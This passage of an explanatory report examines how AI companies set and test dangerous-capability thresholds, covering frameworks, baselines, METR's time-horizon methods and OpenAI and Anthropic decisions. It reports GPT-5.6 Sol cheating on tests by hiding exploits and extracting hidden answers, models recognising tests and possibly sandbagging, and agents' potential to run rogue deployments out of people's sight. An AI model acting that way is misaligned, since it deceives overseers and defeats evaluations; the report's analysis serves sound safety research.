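Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is tolerable, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that sets its own limit also has a financial interest in how strict it is.

Companies currently set the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave final authority to its chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group may review whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these judgments. That adds a check on how the company applies its limits, but the public still has no part in setting them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier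 Safety Frameworks* found that companies had made almost no commitments to seek outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

A regulator could not easily calculate a dangerous-capability threshold alone. Governments have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable, but companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, so both would have to contribute to the calculation. Governments that tolerate different levels of risk might still agree on the same threshold for testing, then respond differently when a model crosses it.

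### What the companies' wording commits them to

Companies have settled on much the same threshold for biology. In the Frontier Model Forum's summary, a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Companies agree less on thresholds for cyber abilities and for AI research. The worry about AI research is that models could improve themselves faster than people can keep them safe.

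The table paraphrases thresholds from three companies' 2025 frameworks. The entry for OpenAI's cyber threshold follows the summary in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with tools available in 2021. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Significantly helps people with basic science backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy a weapon, compared with online resources of 2023. Higher level: substantially improves a moderately resourced state programme | Version 2.0: significantly assists a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0: gives "uplift in reference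 scenarios" |
| **Cyber** | Critical: finds unknown flaws and develops exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | No formal threshold | Version 2.0: two thresholds with numerical benchmarks. Version 3.0: a single definition without them |
| **AI research** | Produces a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher level: fits two years of average progress from 2018 to 2024 into one | Version 2.0: substantially accelerates progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0: substantially accelerates it "from historical rates" |

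Some of this wording has already changed or soon will. Anthropic issued a third version of its policy in February 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Testers can check some of these terms directly. "Online resources of 2023" names a specific period, and in Anthropic's full wording the hypothetical attacker has funding and up to a year. Once everyone agreed which gains were equivalent, testers could use the companies' release dates to check whether a gain took one-fifth as long as before.

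"Significantly" is much harder to check. It could mean that a novice succeeds 10 percent more often or ten times as often, and the same model could cross the threshold under the first reading but not the second. The Forum admits that developers have to use judgment and that this makes companies' results hard to compare. It suggests agreeing on a meaning would be useful.

Companies use "novice" and equivalent terms for different people. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Amazon's framework refers to a "non-subject matter expert", which could cover both a doctor and someone who gave up science at school. A model that helps the doctor with one difficult step may be no use to the other person, who fails at the step before.

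Whether a threat is "novel" is easier to check in cybersecurity than in biology. A software flaw is new for practical purposes if neither the program's maker nor the public databases have a record of it. Biology has no such register for deciding whether a slightly altered pathogen is a novel threat or a known one. OpenAI gives one comparison, a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class used by the American public health authorities. This helps in judging severity more than novelty.

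Small differences in wording can also change a threshold substantially. In Help Net Security's paraphrase, a model reaches OpenAI's critical cyber level if it can independently discover previously unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems. Under OpenAI's own summary, the model must also be able to develop exploits, and do so across many well-protected systems. A model that found a few vulnerabilities but couldn't exploit any of them would meet the threshold as paraphrased but fall well short of the one in OpenAI's summary.

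The number of levels also matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's four levels to two, High and Critical. The lower levels had little practical effect, since the company was willing to release medium-risk models anyway. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that they were still useful because they gave people a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was. In a common protocol, a few levels below the threshold would let outsiders see when a model was approaching it.

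### What should testers compare the model with?

So far, "baseline" has meant the harm expected without AI. The companies use it to mean the tools that testers compare a model with, so a model's measured uplift depends on which tools the testers choose.

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed their baselines at 2021 and 2023 respectively. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline improves as those do. Such a baseline may come to include other companies' AI models, and Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether it should. It is also unclear whether a developer may count its own earlier models.

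The choice of baseline has large effects over several releases. Suppose the limit stays at 1.5 and each new model makes an attacker 1.4 times as effective as the one before. If testers compare each model with its predecessor, none exceeds the limit, yet after five releases the attacker is 1.4<sup>5</sup> = 5.4 times as effective as at the start. The Forum has warned about this "risk creep". With a fixed baseline, the second model exceeds the limit at 1.4<sup>2</sup> = 1.96.

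Fixed baselines have their own problems. The Forum thinks a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run. By 2030, nearly every assistant may be more helpful than the internet of 2021, and the threshold would then flag them all without helping testers distinguish between them. A fixed baseline is also increasingly hard to reproduce in a trial, because the web has changed since 2023 and search engines now give AI-written answers. And if anyone can already download a model that provides the dangerous help, a company may prevent very little by withholding its own.

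That last point is why companies want to take competitors into account. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues see a particular danger in counting models that competitors are expected to release but haven't yet, because each company could then act recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

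Much of the disagreement comes from using one comparison for two decisions. The first is whether a model is dangerous enough to need testing and protection. This depends on the total ability it gives an attacker, which a fixed baseline measures. The second is whether withholding the model would do any good, which depends on what attackers can already get. A rising baseline is a reasonable guide to that decision, but it should not change the threshold for testing and protection. If models everywhere have passed a fixed threshold, governments need to know, because the useful response may then be better vaccines or more resilient networks instead of restrictions on any one company.

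### How the frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, compared these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It covers 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three headings and another the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

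The overall scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33, G42 (an Emirati company) 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what some competitor already does.

The 12 companies' median score for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, was 17 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 28 percent. A company that matched the best practice among them on every criterion would have scored only 39 percent. Eight of the companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical capability thresholds. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or showed that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated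 limit. On this evidence, no company has completed the derivation that Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good private practices but a short document would score badly, and one that ignored an impressive document would score well. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a precise threshold set far too high could earn full marks. They rated Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

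AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because it considered only the text of the frameworks. The findings about missing content are more reliable than the rankings, since anyone can check whether a document contains a number.

Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind dropped its example of doubling the rate of AI progress and its numerical benchmarks for cyber abilities. SaferAI's researchers found no clear justification for the changes. They acknowledge that a company may learn that its original thresholds were badly calibrated, but without a record of the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the company corrected its thresholds or retreated from them.

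### The case against precise numbers

Developers make the serious objection that nobody knows enough to set a precise threshold. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a single test is unlikely to show clearly whether a model has crossed a biology threshold. It wants developers to judge several kinds of evidence together, but thinks the field is too young to know which combination is sufficient. A fixed cutoff could also give false confidence in a model that scored just below it.

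The invented example supports them. Its threshold was a rise in success at one stage from 5 to 7.5 percent. To detect that difference with conventional reliability, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, and no developer is likely to recruit 3,000 amateurs to work in a laboratory. The 7.5 percent figure also came from a baseline that might be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues favour numerical risk limits but warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimate it wanted with "an added veneer of plausibility". They want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them.

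The reply is a stronger argument against treating a number as an automatic verdict than against publishing one. A company that defines "significant" only after seeing the results can choose a definition that its model passes. It can avoid this by stating beforehand which people it has in mind, which tools they would otherwise use, how long they have and roughly what increase would worry it, even if only as a range such as two to five times. Anthropic's 2025 biology threshold specified the people, the tools and the time, but gave no figure for "significantly".

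## How do testers decide whether a model is over a threshold, and what misleads them?

Testers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by looking at indicators, which are measurable results that count as evidence for or against. An indicator might be a score on a set of virology questions, or the share of attempts in which a model takes over a simulated network. Testers rely on indicators because they can't run an experiment in which an amateur tries to start an epidemic with a model's help. They often find it harder to work out what a result is evidence of than to get the result.

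### From a worded threshold to an indicator

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about developers employed at the sites themselves. The system's skill at general programming or at researching the target from outside is then a poor indicator of the risk, because these insiders can already program and already work there. They may lack the ability to move from one computer on the network to more important ones without setting off an alarm. The threshold is therefore the ability to write code that does this and will probably escape standard security software, which testers can check on a network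 they build.

Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts who see the same results agree on whether the model has crossed them. Disagreements do much less harm while testers are designing the test than after they have the results.

A rule-out test is easy enough that failing it is good evidence that the model is below the threshold, but passing it mostly shows that the testers need a harder test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says that if novices working with a model still perform well below experts on key technical tasks in biology, the developer can take this as evidence that those tasks remain a bottleneck. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when novices perform near expert level. It also assumes that the testers chose the right bottleneck, since a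 model that is useless for thinking up new threats might still help someone produce a known one.

### Four kinds of test

Automated tasks cost the least. A computer gives the model questions or small jobs and scores the results, so testers can repeat the tasks many times and compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may not need to test further. But the scores may be only indirectly related to harm. Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver searches for hidden text in a vulnerable system, and the Forum notes that these cover only some aspects of real attacks.

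In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They can follow up on a partly useful answer or try an approach that nobody wrote into the test. This takes longer than an automated test and is harder to repeat, since two teams may reach different conclusions about the same model.

Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. A model may be able to do every step separately but fail when it has to combine them. A range with nobody defending it is easier than most real targets, so success there doesn't prove the model could break into a well-run company.

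In uplift trials, testers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed. These trials match the wording of the biology thresholds most closely, but they require recruits, supervision and often a laboratory. METR's research notes (*Notas de investigación*) describe a pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. This design measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one. Measuring uplift over a search engine would require a third group that uses only a search engine.

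According to the Forum, developers can start by comparing models, then test specific bottlenecks, and simulate a large part of an attack only if the cheaper tests are inconclusive. In practice, they often run several kinds of test at once.

### METR's 2024 protocol

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for one kind of danger, AI systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks on their own. METR wanted a procedure that a small team could finish in about a month with a few million dollars, and that an outside evaluator could check. The protocol is a useful early example because it covers every step from individual tasks to a decision.

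The tasks are grouped into seven levels by how long they would take a person, and the times rise fourfold from each level to the next. A level 2 task might be to repair a Linux server, and a level 4 task might be to replicate a machine-learning paper. At level 6, the model has to find a weakness in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers).

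To calculate a score, testers average the success rates within each level and add the seven averages together to get *L*. They then convert it to a time:

*H* = 4<sup>*L*</sup> / 60 hours

METR gives several example profiles, two of which appear here as models A and B.

| Level | Time a person needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
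| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 16 to 64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 64 to 256 hours | 0% | 20% |

Model A has an *L* of 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34 and an *H* of 1.7 hours. Model B has an *L* of 3.7 and an *H* of 2.8 hours. Every level carries equal weight, so METR can add tasks at one level without systematically shifting the score.

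The scores are fairly close, but Model B is more worrying because it succeeds at a fifth of the tasks that would take a person weeks. Anyone concerned about worms and botnets would care more about those successes than about its failures on ten-minute tasks. An average is useful for following a trend, but it can hide a single dangerous skill. One improvement METR hoped to make was to score different abilities separately.

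Before the scored run, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They work on the prompts, tools and further training using a development set of tasks, then run the model on a separate test set that they haven't tuned it for. They have done enough elicitation if another team couldn't quickly and predictably get better results. METR also wanted testers to give the model a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. When a run scores below full marks, someone reads the record to check whether the model or the software failed.

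Suppose a developer needs to be 95 percent confident that its model is below a threshold, but the 95 percent confidence interval includes that threshold. Under METR's rule, the developer must either rerun all the tasks until the interval no longer includes the threshold, or treat the model as over it. Repeated testing needs a statistical correction, because a tester who can stop whenever the numbers look good will sometimes stop on a lucky result.

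Finally, testers add a margin to the measured score to allow for later gains, such as from a larger training run or several months of work by users, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold. METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds. It offered one threshold for ruling out danger, which it called very conservative: if *H* was below one hour, the developer's next steps, including up to four times more scaling, were unlikely to carry more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe.

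Models soon passed the one-hour threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, although on a somewhat different calculation. A score above an hour meant that the simplest argument for o3's safety no longer applied, but it didn't show that the model was dangerous. In 2024, METR had expected something like this and suggested that a developer should often respond by pausing to build better tests. It also warned that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted.

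### From testing a model to examining a company

METR now fits a curve to each model's results instead of adding up levels. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes. The curve then gives the probability *p* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. In a simple form,

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off. With invented values of *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, the model would succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones.

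A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work alone. The model may be several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the people had little prior context, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

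METR has also changed how it uses a horizon to judge whether a model is over a threshold. In November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR was more interested in that model's successors, since a company can use a powerful model internally before anyone outside has seen it. It therefore extended the trend and judged the risk from models that might arrive over the following six months, assuming no sudden break. This made the margin a period of time, rather than a multiple of compute as in the 2024 protocol.

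METR (2025) then announced a move from assessing one model at a time to periodically assessing each company as a whole. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies shared their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing about it or allowing it, and whether they had a reason and a chance to do so. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust. METR used the capability tests mainly to judge whether the agents were able to do it.

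An assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came close to testing a threshold for AI research directly. After an 11-week investigation inside the company, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, had set its higher AI-research threshold at two years of average progress in one year. METR's interval includes values above and below 2, so this measure could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold. The policy also used a different baseline, average progress from 2018 to 2024.

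Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

### What a handful of attempts can establish

Suppose a model attempts a task *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers can find the highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent level, by setting this probability to 5 percent:

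(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A model that fails all 30 of its test attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 9.5 percent, and with only 3 attempts, all failures, the rate could be as high as 63 percent. Even 9.5 percent may be too high if an attacker can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts at that rate have an 86 percent chance of producing at least one success.

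The formula also applies only to the task the model attempted. METR looked at how a version of GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If testers ran it thirty times on a task it always fails, they would see thirty failures and learn nothing about the tasks it always completes. Testers with a limited budget usually learn more by running the model a few times on each of many tasks.

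Successes are more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2026 a model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) did so in 6 of 10. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rates are about 7 to 65 percent and 26 to 88 percent, which overlap widely. If both versions actually succeeded about half the time, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of comparisons, so the results are weak evidence that the newer version is better. Both versions did complete the attack, however, which is strong evidence that they can do so under those conditions. If a threshold is defined as being able to complete the attack, 3 successes in 10 runs are enough to meet it.

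Uplift trials need larger samples because they look for a difference between two groups. A trial published in February 2026 compared novices who had access to mid-2025 AI models with novices who had only the internet, on a sequence of biology laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 participants with the models completed the sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the first group would have given it the higher completion rate.

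A standard approximation puts the ratio between the groups between about 0.2 and 2.8. A later estimate was that model access made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task in the sequence, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the possibilities that access modestly reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it.

The trial's bearing on a threshold depends on how large an increase "significantly" is meant to describe. If it means ten times as often, the trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models were below the threshold for people like those in the trial. If it means 1.5 times, as in the earlier invented example, the trial is inconclusive, because 1.5 lies well inside both ranges. The result also doesn't carry over to the more capable models released since.

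### Weak elicitation

Testers underestimate a model when they don't give it the tools, time or instructions that a determined user would. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an unusually clear example, though on a test of general ability. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and people can solve essentially all of the games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

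The standard set-up is meant to allow fair comparisons between different companies' models, and 62.7 percent is the better number for that purpose. A dangerous-capability test, however, should measure what a model can do for attackers, who don't have to use the standard set-up. If this had been such a test, with a threshold of 80 percent, testers who used only the standard set-up would have cleared a model that could score almost 100 percent.

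Testers can't try everything, so the Forum suggests matching their effort to the attacker they have in mind. A sophisticated group might remove a model's safety training, while an amateur would rely on tricks already circulating online. For these tests, developers often keep a version of the model that rarely refuses. The Forum also advises testers to distinguish easily fixed problems, such as a bad prompt or a broken tool, from real limits on what the model can do.

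### Tasks that run out

To measure a model's limit, testers need some tasks that it can't do. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 hours to 66, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR could show that the model was better than its predecessors, but not by how much. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

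Task lengths are uncertain because people work at different speeds and some of the times are only experts' guesses. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this might lower the 50 percent horizons of frontier models by about 30 percent, but couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. That uncertainty would make a threshold of, say, 10 hours hard to apply.

Adding longer tasks creates a scoring problem. A computer can easily score only tasks with clear right answers, and much of the work that matters for AI research, such as choosing what to study next, doesn't have them. METR's November 2026 update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).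 In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests of tidy tasks can therefore exaggerate a model's ability to do real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. METR (2026) accepts part of this, noting that horizons for vision-based computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and that an AI's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

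The objection matters more for a threshold like fully replacing a researcher, which requires judgement that tidy tasks leave out, than for one about cyberattacks. A computer can check whether an attacker got in, so automated tests are probably a better guide there.

### Scoring rules

A model can also complete a task in a way the testers didn't intend. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

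METR (2026) worked out the horizon under three rules for treating these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The second interval is wide because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

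Each rule is defensible. If the testers want to know whether the model can do the intended work, a run in which it stole the answer doesn't show that it can, so there is reason not to count the run as a success. But the run doesn't show inability either, which is a reason to exclude it. And if the worry is cyber ability, breaking into the testers' own system arguably demonstrates the skill. Had there been a threshold of 24 hours, the choice of rule would have determined whether this model was over it.

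METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement seems reasonable, but the evaluation that was supposed to provide independent evidence contributed little to it.

### Tests that the model has seen or recognises

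Contamination occurs when a test, or something close to it, gets into a model's training data. Gekker and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which testers check whether a model can discover security flaws by giving it a program with a known one. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may remember how to exploit it. If not, a model with internet access may look it up. Testers can cut off internet access, but real attackers have it, so the test becomes less realistic. The cleanest solution is to use a flaw that nobody has published, but such flaws are hard to find.

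Keeping tasks private helps, and METR runs its private tasks only through providers that retain none of the data. A LessWrong forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that privacy doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2025 the leading models' scores depended mostly on 14 of METR's tasks, and the topic of each was public. A laboratory that trained its model on similar topics could, perhaps unintentionally, raise the model's score without a matching rise in general ability. A reply to the post argued that six years of data and similar trends on other tests still supported the overall pattern. That is good evidence for the trend but weaker evidence for any particular model's score, which is what a threshold decision relies on.

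Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so for a safety threshold it mostly produces false alarms. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could lead testers to miss a dangerous capability, which is the more dangerous error. A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its low score would look like inability. METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

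In a research note of November 2026, METR researchers examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. This gives testers less reason to take good behaviour or a poor score at face value, though it doesn't show that models underperform on purpose or can always distinguish a test from real use. Testers can compare results from different methods and look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks after passing harder ones. They can also read the model's reasoning, but this helps only while that reasoning accurately reflects how the model decides what to do.

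GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, so METR took the discovery of its cheating as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might only have learned to hide it.

### Gains after release

The Forum notes that techniques for using a model often improve rapidly after its release, so months later users can get it to do things that nobody could at launch. Users may also combine two models with different strengths that each failed the test alone.

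Long attacks are especially sensitive to small improvements at each step. In a simplified version of a 32-step attack, where every step is equally hard and independent of the others, a model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes the attack in 19 percent of attempts (0.95<sup>32</sup>). If better tools raise the rate for each step to 98 percent, it completes the attack in 52 percent of attempts. Testers might not notice a gain of three percentage points on the separate steps, but it nearly triples the attack's success rate.

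The Forum suggests leaving a margin for later improvement when setting the pass mark, or giving results an expiry date. Neither helps much once a developer has released the weights for anyone to download, because the developer can't add safeguards to other people's copies. METR's protocol therefore called for the margin for such a model to cover any further training users might do.

### How far tests lag behind ability

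*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models these delays mathematically. It places all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10 and assumes that an AI model's true level rises over time. It also assumes that testers see only the most severe danger their tests have detected, which can be lower than the true level but never higher.

The key quantity is the sensitivity of the tests, *k*, which is the rate at which they detect dangers at a given point on the scale. If *k* is constant and the model has gone a distance *d* past the threshold, the probability that the testers still haven't noticed is

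*P*(missed) = exp(−*kd*)

With a threshold at 5 and a top level of 10, *d* can reach 5. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the probability that the testers never notice is exp(−2.5) = 0.08. When they do notice, they are about 1.5 units late on average. Raising the sensitivity to 2 cuts the average delay to 0.5 units and makes a complete miss very unlikely.

Then Bova and colleagues let the good tests run out just above the threshold. Sensitivity drops to 0.1 from level 6 upwards, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The weaker set of tests now covers one unit at 0.5 and four units at 0.1, so the probability of missing the crossing altogether is

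exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−0.9) = 0.41

With the stronger tests, the probability of a miss is exp(−2.4), or about 9 percent. If the threshold lies in the region where the tests are poor, that probability rises above 80 percent in both cases.

Because the units are arbitrary, the results don't show how many months late real testers are. The model also leaves out false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity, although model B's uneven results show that this is a simplification. Still, it explains why METR's shortage of long tasks would be a problem even if today's tests could still reach the threshold. If the tests stop at the threshold, testers get only one good chance to notice a crossing, without the further chances that harder tests would give them as the AI improves. Testing only beyond the threshold is no better, because testers then get little warning that it is near. Bova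 and colleagues recommend dividing the work between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers that no model has yet shown.

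## What happened when models reached the companies' own thresholds?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to apply their thresholds to real models. At first, the tests did not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the companies added safeguards anyway. Later decisions were harder because the safeguards were more burdensome and both companies were changing their policies.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

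Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Until 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to protect against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed ASL-3 if it reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below one.

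Claude Opus 4 fell into the second group. Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic had been able to rule out that need for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Acting early also gave the company time to improve the protections before they became essential.

One new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They target long, step-by-step help rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that repeatedly defeat the safeguards. It expected people to find new ones and offered rewards for reporting them.

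Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls for the weights. For example, two people must approve access to them, and the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because weights are large files, this limit gives security staff much longer to notice a theft. If a model's weights took up one terabyte (an invented figure), copying them would take about two hours at a gigabit per second, but nine days at a hundredth of that speed.

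Outsiders could test part of this decision, since anyone with an account could try to jailbreak the released model. They could not inspect the security controls. Anthropic had also left open whether the model had reached the threshold, so outsiders had no finding to check.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a web browser and run code, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices as much as that level requires.

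ChatGPT agent's results on biology tests were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent did no better. It beat most experts on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge but scored below the median expert at finding errors in written protocols.

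OpenAI also gave seven outside experts three to five hours each with a version that rarely refused. They thought it would mainly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

This evidence seems to concern someone more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition. The trend persuaded the company. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. That is a sensible answer to "risk creep", although it leaves open how many improvements are enough. A less cautious company could have seen the same results and waited for another release. OpenAI soon treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High on similar grounds.

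The designation required OpenAI to add protections against misuse and theft, and its argument that the model was safe to release then depended on those protections working. In NTI's *Risky Business*, a security institute praised the company for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its tests. SecureBio's involvement gave outsiders some independent evidence, but that evidence was fragile. Partway through the testing, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and its scores on two tests fell below o3's. A low score on those tests would therefore have been a poor reason to rule out a dangerous capability.

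### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

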